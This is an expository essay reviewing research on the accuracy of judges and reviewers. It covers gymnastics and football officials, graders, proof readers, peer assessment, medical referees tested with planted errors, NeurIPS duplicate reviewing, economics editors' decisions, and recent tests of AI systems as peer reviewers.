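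Veit also summarises an experiment by Plessner and Schallies in which 40 judges and 40 students assessed the cross, a position in which a gymnast hangs between two rings with his arms stretched out sideways. The judges were much more accurate than the students. Few people can hold a cross, so most of that advantage presumably came from training and watching other gymnasts, though some of the judges may once have been able to hold one. The judges were also more affected than the students by the viewing angle.

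### Other sports

Having played also seems to help officials more in some sports than in others. Pizzera and Raab surveyed 370 German officials in football, handball, ice hockey and trampoline in 2012. According to Pizzera's later review, officiating experience was the best predictor of performance in every sport except football, where years of watching were a better predictor. Years as an athlete also predicted performance in ice hockey and trampoline.

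These results are weaker evidence than the beam and vault experiments. The measures of performance were written exams and evaluations by observers and coaches, and an observer may simply prefer a referee with a long career. One of the curves also shows performance improving over the first ten years of watching, not improving again until year 25, and then improving once more, which is hard to explain except by chance.

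Even the trampoline result is in some doubt. The manuscript *Exploring the influence of judging experience on individual differences in figure skating* cites the same survey for the opposite conclusion, that experience as an athlete mattered most for trampoline judges and officiating experience hardly mattered. Pizzera co-wrote the survey, so her account is probably more reliable.

In a pole-vaulting experiment that Pizzera describes, judges, athletes and spectators watched vaults and decided whether the vaulter had illegally steadied the bar or pushed it back into place. The athletes had no practice at this task but were about as accurate as the judges, some of whom had been athletes too. The spectators were less accurate than both groups.

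*Foul or dive?* (2012) describes an attempt to separate the effects of playing football from those of watching it. The participants were referees, skilled players, novices, and fans in wheelchairs, who had watched a lot of football but had little experience of playing it. They decided whether a falling player had been fouled or was pretending, and a panel with replays from several angles supplied the reference verdicts. Referees and players did best, and Pizzera reports that the fans did no better than the novices. Watching for pleasure therefore doesn't seem to teach people to spot a dive. Judges watch differently, because they have a rule to apply and perhaps a supervisor who points out their mistakes.

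None of these comparisons shows that learning to do something makes a person a better judge of it, because people who are already good at judging movement may be more likely to become athletes. A training experiment by Pizzera and Raab is better evidence. One group of footballers practised faking fouls for six weeks, a second group watched, and a third did neither. All three groups judged video clips of doubtful fouls. Straight after the training, the groups that had practised or watched showed no benefit, but in a later test the players who had practised were more accurate. This delayed effect is hard to interpret, particularly since Pizzera's own review concludes that practising the dive "did not improve accurate perception".

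The skating manuscript compares people who had the same ability but different training in judging. Three qualified judges and three skaters scored 30 double Axels, a jump with two and a half turns, from the 2019 World Championships. All six had passed a test that requires a double Axel. On a scale from −5 to +5, the judges' scores differed from the official scores by 1.06 points on average and the skaters' by 0.91, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

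The judges agreed with one another more than the skaters did on five of the six scoring criteria, apparently because of their training. On whether a jump looked effortless, the agreement coefficient was 0.28 among the judges and 0.07 among the skaters. But the judges came no closer to the official scores than the skaters did. The judges held a junior qualification, and with only three people in each group this is closer to an anecdote than a result. It still illustrates how training can raise agreement without raising accuracy.

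A related paper, *Action Quality Assessment Model Using Specialists’ Gaze Location and Kinematics Data*, reports that both groups made larger errors on the second half of the jumps, which included the top-ranked skaters. The paper attributes this to the skaters' reputations. Alternatively, the best jumps may have been harder for these participants to tell apart, which would matter a great deal for judging above one's own ability. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations because the famous skaters were also the best ones.

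### Marking other people's grammar

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning gave students a test of grammar in standard written English and asked them to estimate how well they had done. Some weeks later, the researchers invited back the lowest and highest scorers and had them mark other students' tests. The low scorers' marks followed the real scores much less closely than the high scorers' marks did.

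A simplified model shows why this would happen. Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that a grader without an answer key marks an answer right if it matches her own. A strong grader, who is right 90 per cent of the time, will match an equally good test-taker on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent

of the questions, and will match someone who guesses on 50 per cent. The true gap between those two test-takers is 40 points, and she sees 32 of them. A grader who is right 60 per cent of the time gives the same two people 58 and 50 per cent, so she sees a gap of only 8 points. In general, the share of the gap that a grader can see is 2a − 1, where a is her own rate of right answers. If she shares a misconception with the people she is marking, she does even worse, because she gives them credit for it.

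In this model, how well a grader can grade answers depends entirely on how well she can do the task herself, but only because she has neither an answer key nor the reasoning behind each answer.

After marking the other tests, the students estimated their own performance again. The strong students raised their estimates. They had apparently assumed that other people found the test as easy as they did, and seeing the other answers corrected this. The weak students did not lower their estimates, although they had just seen better work than their own. If they marked those answers by comparing them with their own, they would have mistaken better answers for wrong ones.

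The paper is better known for the wider finding that poor performers overestimate themselves most. Critics have objected that much of this pattern could be a statistical artefact, since it can appear even when nobody has more insight than anyone else. If all students are equally good, their scores differ only by luck, and everyone guesses that they did better than 60 per cent of the others, the bottom quarter will on average be at the 12.5th percentile and seem to overestimate themselves by 47.5 points. The top quarter will on average be at the 87.5th percentile and seem to underestimate themselves by 27.5 points.

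This objection does not apply in the same way to the marking results, because they compare graders' marks with other people's actual scores. If luck put some students in the wrong group, it probably made the two groups look more alike as graders than they really were. The marking results are less well known than the wider effect, but they are better evidence on whether people who do a task poorly also judge it poorly.

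### Reading proofs

A proof gives reasons as well as an answer, which should make it easier to judge. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), Annie and John Selden interviewed a small number of undergraduates who judged several student-written arguments for the theorem that if the square of a positive whole number is a multiple of 3, so is the number. At first the students were about as accurate as if they had guessed. By the end of the interview, after they had thought the arguments over and answered questions about them, most of their verdicts were right.

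The students were reading more carefully by then, though nobody had taught them to write better proofs in the meantime. They may also have suspected that a researcher who keeps asking about an argument thinks something is wrong with it. For example, an argument might begin with a number 3m and show that its square, 9m², is a multiple of 3. Every line would be correct, but the argument would prove the converse of the theorem. A student who checks only the algebra will accept it, but one who asks what it was supposed to prove can reject it, even if she could not have written a correct proof herself.

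In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock compared the eye movements of beginning undergraduates and research mathematicians. The undergraduates spent proportionately more time on surface features of the arguments, such as formulae. The mathematicians looked back and forth more between consecutive lines, which suggests that they were looking for the unstated reason why one line followed from another. Supplying these missing steps is the part of a referee's work that requires some productive ability.

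The experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from being able to write proofs, because research mathematicians have also read thousands of them, marked students' work and refereed papers. Testing a mathematician who had done all of this reading but never proved anything would help separate the two effects, if such a person exists.

Even among mathematicians, skill at producing proofs does not guarantee the same verdict. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, Keith Weber and Alcock showed more than a hundred research mathematicians a short argument from undergraduate calculus. It concerns the integral of 1/x, for which the usual rule for powers of x does not work, since the rule would require dividing by zero. The argument applies the rule to nearby powers and then lets the power approach −1. In terms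 of areas under the curve from 1 to x, the rule gives

(x^(k+1) − 1)/(k + 1),

and as k approaches −1, this approaches the natural logarithm of x, which is the right answer.

The argument's weak point is its last step, which assumes that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit. This is true here but false in some other cases, so a strict reader will want a justification. The mathematicians disagreed substantially on whether the argument was a valid proof. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and most people who accepted it did not change their minds after hearing an objection other mathematicians had raised.

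Presumably they could all have written a satisfactory proof of this result. They disagreed mostly about how much a proof may leave out, so more mathematical ability would not have settled the disagreement. This kind of disagreement also makes accuracy harder to define, because a researcher would have to choose a standard of proof before scoring these mathematicians as right or wrong. The problem is smaller for an outright error, such as a false lemma, than for an omission that some readers consider harmless.

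### Students who mark each other

Online courses have produced a large amount of data on weak and strong judges, because the teachers cannot mark tens of thousands of assignments themselves. Chris Piech and colleagues, in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (2013), analysed students' marks for one another's work in a course on designing computer interfaces. They treated each mark as

mark = true score + grader's bias + random error,

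where a grader's bias is how generous or severe she is on average. In one version of the model, the random error could be smaller for graders whose own work had scored higher.

Students with higher scores did tend to grade more consistently, but allowing for this improved the estimates of true scores only a little. Most of the improvement came from correcting for bias, because much of the error in peer marks came from students grading too generously or too severely. The sports students in the vault experiment had the same fault, which is one of the easiest to correct. Weak students' marks were still useful, and the marking scheme probably helped those students most.

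In *Peer Assessment Without Assessment Criteria* (2014), Ian Jones and Alcock asked first-year mathematics students to answer a question on their understanding of calculus with several variables. The students then chose the better answer from pairs of other students' work, without a marking scheme. Jones and Alcock used a statistical model to turn these choices into a ranking. They compared it with rankings by expert mathematicians and by novices without the relevant mathematics, and with the students' results in other tests.

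The first-year students' ranking was close to the experts', although the students had only just learned the material and many of them must have judged answers better than their own. Comparing answers helps because a person who could not say what mark an answer deserves may still see that it is better than another. It also removes the effect of a grader's severity, since a grader who is harsh on everyone will choose the same answer as a generous one. However, the ranking combined many students' choices, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how often one student chose correctly. Some of the agreement may also reflect things anyone can see, such as an answer's length and how clearly it is written.

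### How much productive ability adds

For judges who already have training, being able to do the task seems to help modestly on average. The beam experiment suggests a large effect, but the vault experiment found none, and the beam judges may have been too similar in training to reveal the value of their judging experience. The ability probably matters more when a judge must perceive something quickly, with no written reasons and no replay.

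Experiments on written work measure less directly how much being able to produce the work helps a judge, because nobody has compared equally trained judges who differ only in that ability. A person marking bare answers without a key depends almost entirely on what she knows. If she has a written argument, a marking scheme or a second answer for comparison, she can judge much better than her own work would suggest.

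In all of these experiments, other people could do the work being judged, so researchers who measured accuracy could get the correct verdicts from expert judges, film measurements or an answer key.

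## Experiments on journal referees with planted errors and repeated reviews

To measure how accurately a journal referee reads, a researcher has to know what is wrong with the paper, and nobody knows that about an ordinary submission. One solution is to put mistakes into a paper on purpose, send it out for review and count how many of these *planted errors* each referee reports. This count measures accuracy and not just agreement among referees. But a referee who complained about every line would catch every error, so a full test would also need sound papers, to show how often referees object to things that are right.

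### Three tests at medical journals

William Baxt and colleagues published one of the first large tests in 1998. They wrote a fictitious report of a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine, with 10 major and 13 minor errors, and sent it to the 262 referees of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of the 203 who reviewed it, 117 recommended rejection, 67 revision and 15 acceptance. The referees who rejected the paper had found 39 per cent of the major errors, those who asked for a revision 30 per cent, and those who accepted it 17 per cent. About two thirds of all the referees did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

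In the same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues reported a similar test at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They introduced eight weaknesses into a paper already accepted for publication and sent it to 420 referees, of whom 221 replied. On average, these referees commented on two of the eight. Godlee's team mainly wanted to know whether referees do better if they don't know who the authors are, or if they have to sign their reports. Neither condition changed how many weaknesses the referees found.

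The largest of the three tests also took place at the *BMJ*. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*) sent 607 referees three papers over several months. Each paper had nine major and five minor errors in its methods. The papers were previously published reports of randomised trials, with new titles and the authors' names removed. The referees found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

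| Journal | Referees who replied | Serious errors planted | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 1998 | 203 | 10 | about 34% |
| *BMJ*, 1998 | 221 | 8 | about 25% |
| *BMJ*, 2008 (three papers) | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 | 29% to 33% |

(The numbers of referees per paper in the last row come from *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing.)

Journals usually ask more than one referee, which helps. If each referee had a 30 per cent chance of noticing any given error, three working independently would together find 66 per cent of the errors. In practice some errors are much easier to notice than others. At the *BMJ*, referees most often spotted biased randomisation, a flawed procedure for deciding which patients get which treatment. Over 60 per cent of the referees who rejected the papers reported it. Suppose that three of the nine errors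 are this easy to notice and that only 15 per cent of referees notice each of the other six. The average referee still finds 30 per cent of the errors, but three referees together now find only 57 per cent, because all three will often miss the errors that few referees know to look for.

The *BMJ* experiment also tested whether training improved reviews. Schroter, Black and colleagues (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004) randomly assigned the referees to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. On the next paper, the self-taught group found 3.14 major errors on average, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. About six months after the training, the trained groups were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

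Training also made referees more likely to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92 per cent of the self-taught group did so, compared with 76 per cent of the untrained group. All three papers deserved rejection, so the change could reflect better judgement or just greater harshness. The trained referees also found more errors, which suggests that harshness was not the whole explanation.

Later studies also found little or no benefit from training. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines four trials of workshops, self-teaching, mentoring and feedback, with 616 referees in all. It reports no effect on the quality of their reviews, although the trials varied a good deal. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, concludes from a wider set of ten studies that training may slightly improve how well referees detect errors.

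### Effort or ability

Referees may miss errors because they are in a hurry, not because they are unable to find them. In the *BMJ* trial, they spent just under two hours on each paper, on average. They were unpaid, they knew the papers were part of a study, and the topics were outside their specialities. Schroter and colleagues also suggest that some referees stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper.

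Stopping early does not explain the missed errors well. If it were the main reason, referees who rejected a paper should have reported fewer errors than those who did not, but in both Baxt's test and the later *BMJ* trial they reported more. Fewer than 40 per cent of the *BMJ* referees who did not reject a paper mentioned its biased randomisation, and these referees had not found enough faults to justify stopping early.

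Haste is harder to rule out, but there is some evidence that it isn't the full explanation. The trained referees found up to one more major error per paper without spending noticeably longer, so the untrained referees had apparently missed some errors because they did not know to look for them. The knowledge they lacked may be shallow if a day's training can supply it.

The evidence on whether spending more time improves a review is mixed. Nick Black and colleagues studied reviews of 420 manuscripts at the *BMJ* in 1998, and their abstract reports that review quality rose with the time a referee spent, up to three hours but not beyond. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) summarizes the same study as finding that time did not predict quality after adjusting for other factors. Either way, the referees chose how long to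 spend, and a confusing paper takes longer to read than a clear one. A better test would randomly assign some referees to read for an hour and others for a week, or pay referees for each real error they found, but none of these experiments did either.

Limited effort probably explains a good part of the missed errors, since the Seldens' undergraduates also judged proofs better after a second look. The planted-error results are therefore best read as measuring what referees find under normal working conditions, rather than what they could find if they had a strong reason to keep looking.

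These averages may also be too high. Only 48 per cent of the referees whom Schroter and colleagues considered were eligible and agreed to take part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

### Two committees for the same paper

Planted errors test whether referees notice mistakes, but many editorial decisions depend on whether a sound paper is good enough to publish. Researchers can't plant a known amount of importance in a paper, so to study these decisions they can have two groups of referees review the same paper separately. Such repeated reviews measure how often the groups reach the same decision, not whether that decision is correct.

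NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences, has twice sent some of its submissions to two independent committees. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the programme in 2014, did this with about a tenth of the submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. In 2021 the committees did not know that a second group was judging the same papers.

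| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The last row shows what would happen if both committees drew lots. If each accepts a share p of the papers at random, they will disagree on a share

2p(1 − p).

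In 2021 the average acceptance rate for these papers was 22.7 per cent, so two committees choosing at random at that rate would split on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 per cent, of them. The real committees split about a third less often. The 2021 split rate is slightly too low, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees split on 26.6 per cent, compared with 38.7 per cent by chance.

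These percentages make the process look more consistent than it would seem to an author, because both committees rejected most papers. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A lottery with the 2021 acceptance rate would have rejected 77 per cent of them. In 24 cases in 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

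The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021, one set of committees picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special mention and the other set picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. That overlap was 8 per cent better than chance. The earlier model of a noisy judge predicts this pattern if the best papers differ less in quality. The conference also chose these papers partly for their interest to a broad audience, which leaves more room for taste.

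Few of the split decisions seem to have arisen because one committee missed an outright error. Only four papers that one committee had accepted were finally rejected for what the chairs considered a fatal flaw. When the chairs asked senior committee members about the split decisions, 48 per cent of the answers were that the paper was borderline. In 45 per cent the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7 per cent the respondent thought the other committee had been right. These figures would not include errors that both committees missed.

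Authors disagree in this way too, even about papers they wrote themselves. In a survey at the same conference, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time on which of two was better, though they presumably knew both far better than any referee did.

### What the 2014 scores predicted

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the 2014 scores after seven years. They first divided each referee's score into three parts:

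score = quality that all referees see + the referee's general severity + the referee's own opinion of this paper.

The referees' shared view of a paper's quality had a variance of 1.28, differences in their severity 0.24, and their individual opinions 1.27. After correction for severity, about half of the variation in a typical score was therefore opinion that other referees did not share. The model implies a correlation of 0.50 between the two committees' average scores, close to the observed 0.55.

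That comparison is less reassuring than it looks. The figure of 0.50 is what the model implies for two single referees. Averaging over three referees cancels some of their individual opinions, so for two committees of three it implies

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75.

The committees agreed less than the model predicted. One possible reason is that referees on the same committee influenced each other during discussion. Some of what the model treated as shared quality would then have been only an opinion shared within one committee.

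Cortes and Lawrence then compared the scores with later citations, using a logarithmic scale so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere, and found a correlation of 0.22. They concluded that the process identified poor papers better than it identified good ones.

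"Good" seems too strong a word for a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in citations. Selection may also explain part of the difference between the accepted and rejected papers, because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores. If scores were related to citations in the same way throughout, and the committees had accepted the top-scoring quarter, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would correspond to about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed correlation of 0.05 is lower, but the sample is small enough that chance could explain much of the gap.

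Referees' marks for whether a paper might have a major impact predicted citations slightly better than their quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.16 among accepted papers. The referees' confidence in their own reviews had the highest correlation, 0.25, possibly because clear papers make referees confident and also attract citations. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Citations measure success rather than correctness, so these results don't show how well the referees caught errors.

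### Which referees review well

Referees seem to differ in how many errors they find. In the first *BMJ* paper, they found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If all the referees had been equally good and found each error independently, chance would have produced a standard deviation of no more than about 1.4, so some must have been more careful or knowledgeable than others.

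Editors would like to know in advance which referees will write good reviews. Callaham and Tercier studied 2,856 reviews by 306 referees at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where editors rate every review from 1 to 5. Academic rank, training in statistics or critical appraisal, and having led a funded research project did not predict better reviews. Working at a university hospital did, and so did some experience on editorial boards or grant panels, but the effects were small. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, a statistical model that combined all the information would have picked out the acceptable one about 52 times in 100, hardly better than chance.

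The journal had already stopped using referees who regularly wrote poor reviews, which makes the remaining ones harder to tell apart. But earlier studies that Callaham and Tercier summarise found much the same. In Black's study at the *BMJ*, being under 40 and having training in epidemiology or statistics were associated with better reviews, but these two characteristics explained only 2 per cent of the variation in quality. Publication experience was not associated with better reviews. In a study of 201 referees by Evans and colleagues, prolific authors wrote no better reviews than others. In Stossel's study of a year's reviews at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, referees with high rank and a reputation as leaders in their field produced the smallest share of good reviews. They were also the most likely to refuse to review.

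Referees miss most of the serious errors in a paper, and referees who have published less do not seem to write worse reviews. These are separate findings, and even together they do not show that referees fail because they are not good enough researchers, or that research ability has nothing to do with refereeing. None of these studies measured how well referees could design a trial themselves and then counted the errors they missed in someone else's. The studies also do not show whether less productive referees miss more errors.

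A publication record is also a poor measure of the ability to produce research, because it depends on age, field and co-authors. The most successful researchers are probably the busiest, so they could be better judges and still write worse reviews. Nearly all the referees were working researchers or academic doctors, so the studies provide little evidence about people who could not do research at all.

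Editors' ratings of referees are related to how many errors the referees find, although editors also value constructive reviews. In 1998 Michael Callaham and colleagues compared editors' ratings of 124 referees with the number of flaws each had reported in a fictitious manuscript, and found a correlation of 0.53. Anything that strongly affected the detection of errors should therefore have had some effect on the ratings.

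Two studies of inexperienced referees suggest that the right preparation can matter more than seniority. In one, early-career researchers received training and an online checklist for judging whether reports of randomised trials included all the necessary information. According to *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, they detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. A checklist suits this task well because it lists what a report should contain. Recognising that a method is wrong for the question may require more knowledge of the subject.

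In the other study, at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues recruited novice reviewers from outside the usual pool, selected them using a trial review and guided them through the process. Senior members of the programme committee rated the novices' reviews more highly, on average, than those of the regular reviewers. This is good evidence that a conference can find capable reviewers among people with little experience, but much weaker evidence that experience is useless, because the novices had passed a test that the regular reviewers had not taken and may have been keener to impress.

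### Adding AI to the process

Researchers have recently revived the planted-error design to test AI systems. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

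We cannot conclude from the 71 per cent and the *BMJ* referees' 30 per cent that the machine is the better judge, because the papers and errors were different and no human referees took part in Litvak's test. He had also discarded a first set of errors because the models found them too easily. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 on each, and he did not check how many of the comments that were not about the planted errors were right. An editor would still have to decide which comments to believe.

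In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) test AI systems on 357 errors in 30 preprints from astrophysics and machine learning. They also give each system clean copies of the papers so that they can count false alarms.

Results also depend heavily on the model and the instructions. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 conference manuscripts and tested two older models. The models detected 12.1 per cent of the errors when simply asked for a review, and 22.2 per cent when one additional sentence told them to verify the paper. The lower figure therefore understated what they could do. Human referees who receive only a general request for a review may also catch fewer errors than they could.

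In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged 81.8 per cent of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. AI reviewers could therefore add a good deal to a human panel, though they may or may not make the human referees themselves more accurate. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two human reviewers, so a panel of only AI reviewers would lose some of the variety that makes a second opinion useful.

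Conferences have tried AI assistance on a much larger scale, but have mostly measured its success in other ways. At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an AI system gave feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews. According to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), 26.6 per cent of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, adopting 12,222 suggestions. The system was designed to make reviews clearer and more useful to authors, so these numbers do not measure whether reviewers found more errors. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) reports that reviewers at the same conference welcomed help with clarity but doubted the feedback's value on substance.

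AAAI, another large AI conference, supplied complete AI reviews for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses, in which participants preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. However, participants who had overlooked an error themselves could not have marked a review down for missing it.

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a plan for a more direct test of what AI feedback adds after people have reviewed a paper alone. In this small trial, 50 students from one laboratory will each submit a review that they can no longer change, and then either receive AI feedback or continue unaided for the same length of time. Without the equal time, any improvement might come only from a second look at the paper.

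## Records from journals and contests

Experiments with planted errors use only a few papers, but a journal's files contain thousands of real decisions, and researchers can check several years later what became of the papers. Card and DellaVigna (2020), in *What Do Editors Maximize?*, matched submissions at four leading economics journals to the citations they later received. They also knew how much each referee had published, so they could compare the judgement of more and less productive economists.

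### Four economics journals

*What Do Editors Maximize?* (Card and DellaVigna, 2017), an earlier version of the study, describes 29,868 papers submitted between 2003 and 2013. Editors rejected about 42 per cent of them without consulting referees (*desk rejection*) and asked for 8 per cent to be revised and resubmitted. The main analysis uses the 15,177 papers that went to at least two referees, whose recommendations ranged from "definitely reject" to "accept". Citation counts came from Google Scholar in 2015. Google Scholar also counts citations to unpublished papers, so a rejected paper could still have a high count.

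The study's model splits a paper's quality into three parts:

log(quality) = referees' recommendations + facts on file + remainder.

The facts on file are the authors' recent publications, the number of authors and the field. The data determine how much weight each fact and recommendation gets. The remainder is the part of a paper's quality that the facts and recommendations do not reveal. An editor gets a noisy impression of this part by reading the paper, allows for the noise, and invites a revision if her estimate of the total quality exceeds a threshold.

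In the simplest model, editors want only quality, and citations measure it without bias. Each piece of information should then count in the decision in proportion to how well it predicts citations. If any piece doesn't, either editors also want something else or citations are a biased measure, and the files alone can't show which.

Recommendations turned out to be strongly related to citations. For papers with exactly two referees, the averages were:

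| The two recommendations | Typical citations | Share invited to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Both "definitely reject" | 2 | 0% |
| Both "reject" | 6 | 0.3% |
| Both "weak revise and resubmit" | 11 | 24% |
| One "reject", one "strong revise and resubmit" | 12 | 36% |
| Both "revise and resubmit" | 22 | 79% |
| Both "strong revise and resubmit" | 30 | 92% |

(The typical citations are averages on a nearly logarithmic scale, converted back into citations.)

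Pairs of referees agreed only modestly, with a rank correlation of about 0.25, but their combined opinion still separated papers with a few citations from papers with dozens.

Someone who had not read the papers could have predicted their citations about as well as the referees did. The referees' recommendations, together with the journal and year of submission, explained 20 per cent of the variation in citations. Replacing the recommendations with the authors' publication records, the number of authors and the field also explained 20 per cent. Using both kinds of information raised the figure to 26 per cent, so the recommendations did add some information that the other facts lacked.

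Editors mostly followed the referees. Compared with a unanimous "definitely reject", a unanimous "revise and resubmit" added 1.96 to a paper's predicted log citations and 4.62 to the score that predicts the editor's decision, about 2.4 times as much. Having an author with eight or more recent publications, compared with none, added 1.05 to predicted log citations and 0.49 to the decision score, about half as much. Relative to the recommendations, editors gave authors' publication records only about a fifth of the weight that would have maximised citations.

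### Referees who publish more

In their 2020 article, Card and DellaVigna found that the recommendations of highly published referees predicted citations no better than those of other referees, yet editors gave the highly published referees' recommendations significantly more weight. They had already reported in the working paper that referees varied little in reliability.

The extra weight need not have done much damage. Suppose two referees are equally accurate and make independent errors, each with a variance of 1. The average of their scores has an error variance of 1/2. If the editor counts one referee twice as much as the other, it rises to

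(2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9,

which makes the typical error only about 5 per cent larger. An editor could easily go on doing this for a whole career without noticing.

Editors may also have had a good reason for it, because citations are an incomplete measure of what a referee contributes. Random noise in citations would make the comparison less precise without systematically making better referees look worse. The larger problem is that citations may be a very poor measure of whether a paper is sound.

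A survey in the working paper provides some evidence of this. Seventy-four economists made 148 comparisons between pairs of papers from top journals. They tended to rate the more cited paper as more important. The ratio of citations explained 17 per cent of the variation in ratings of importance, but only 1 per cent in ratings of rigour. Refereeing at these journals would already have removed many of the least rigorous papers. Even so, a referee who is exceptionally good at spotting invalid arguments would probably get little credit in a study that measures success by citations.

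Another complication is that publication itself attracts citations. Among papers with a similar predicted chance of being sent back for revision, those that editors sent back had about twice as many citations as those they rejected. For submissions from 2012 and 2013, few of which could have appeared in print by 2015, the gap was about 35 per cent. Card and DellaVigna conclude that publication may explain about half of the apparent value of the editor's own judgement at this stage.

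This effect should have made the highly published referees' predictions look more accurate. Editors followed their advice more closely, so the papers they liked were more likely to be published and receive the extra citations. The effect therefore can't explain why these referees predicted no better than the others.

The way editors choose referees is a more serious difficulty. An editor who asks someone with no recent publications usually has a reason, such as an excellent dissertation on the same topic. The less published referees in these files may therefore be better judges than most people with similar publication records. If so, the two groups could predict equally well even if people who publish more tend to be better judges across the profession.

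The less published referees were also qualified specialists. "Highly published" refers to articles in 35 leading journals over a few years, and most of the other referees could presumably have written a competent paper in the same field. The result is good evidence that an editor gains little predictive accuracy by choosing the more prolific of two suitable economists. Like the studies of medical referees, it provides almost no evidence about people who could not do research at all.

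In a study with other colleagues, Card and DellaVigna found no difference between female and male referees in how informative their recommendations were or how much weight editors gave them. The extra weight editors gave some referees seems to reflect a specific belief about publication records. Refereeing studies at medical journals don't support that belief either.

### What editors see on a first reading

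In the working paper, submissions that editors sent to referees later received about twice as many citations as desk-rejected ones with similar facts on file, though economists often complain that desk rejections are arbitrary. The implied correlation between the editor's first impression and the part of citations that those facts did not predict was 0.32, so the editor could foresee about 10 per cent of the variation in that part.

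Publication in the journal could explain part of this gap. But among papers the journal rejected, those that had gone to referees still had about 1.8 times as many citations as those rejected at the desk, and the journal's prestige could not have helped either group. The referees' reports may have led to improvements in the papers, although the reports would have to be very good to nearly double a paper's citations.

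Editors also know things that aren't in the data, including an author's reputation and which papers people are already discussing at seminars. The correlation of 0.32 therefore reflects what editors know when they decide, and only some of that comes from reading the paper.

On average, the papers that editors desk-rejected from authors with four or more recent publications later received more citations than the papers they sent to referees from authors with at most one. Either citations overstate the quality of well-known authors' work, or editors and referees hold those authors to a higher standard. The economists in the survey also said how many citations each paper in a pair deserved relative to the other, and on average they would have reduced the prolific authors' relative citations by only 2 per cent. Card and DellaVigna take this as evidence of a higher standard. But the respondents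 saw the actual citation counts before they answered, which may have kept their answers close to those counts.

*Understanding Expert Choices Using Decision Time* (Card, DellaVigna and colleagues, 2024) estimates that decisions would be almost as good if no editor or referee took longer than the current median time. Much of an editorial delay is time when nobody is reading the submission, so this estimate is weak evidence of how much a referee could find in a week of careful work.

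### Where rejected papers went

Papers rejected by one journal are often published in another. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* reports that of 331 articles rejected by a single journal, 243 later appeared in 84 other journals. Those that had gone to referees were 1.5 times as likely to be published eventually as those that had not. Submitting elsewhere puts a paper before another set of judges, which limits the damage from a mistaken rejection.

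In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2014), Siler, Lee and Bero followed manuscripts submitted to elite medical journals. According to the Chengdu Institute of Biology's *分析科学同行评审的有效性* (2015), the data covered 1,008 manuscripts from 2003 and 2004 at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The judgements were sensible on average. Papers that editors rejected without review later had fewer citations than those they sent to referees, and papers that referees scored lower had fewer than those they scored higher.

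At the very top the journals did badly. They had rejected all 14 of the most cited manuscripts, 12 of them without review.

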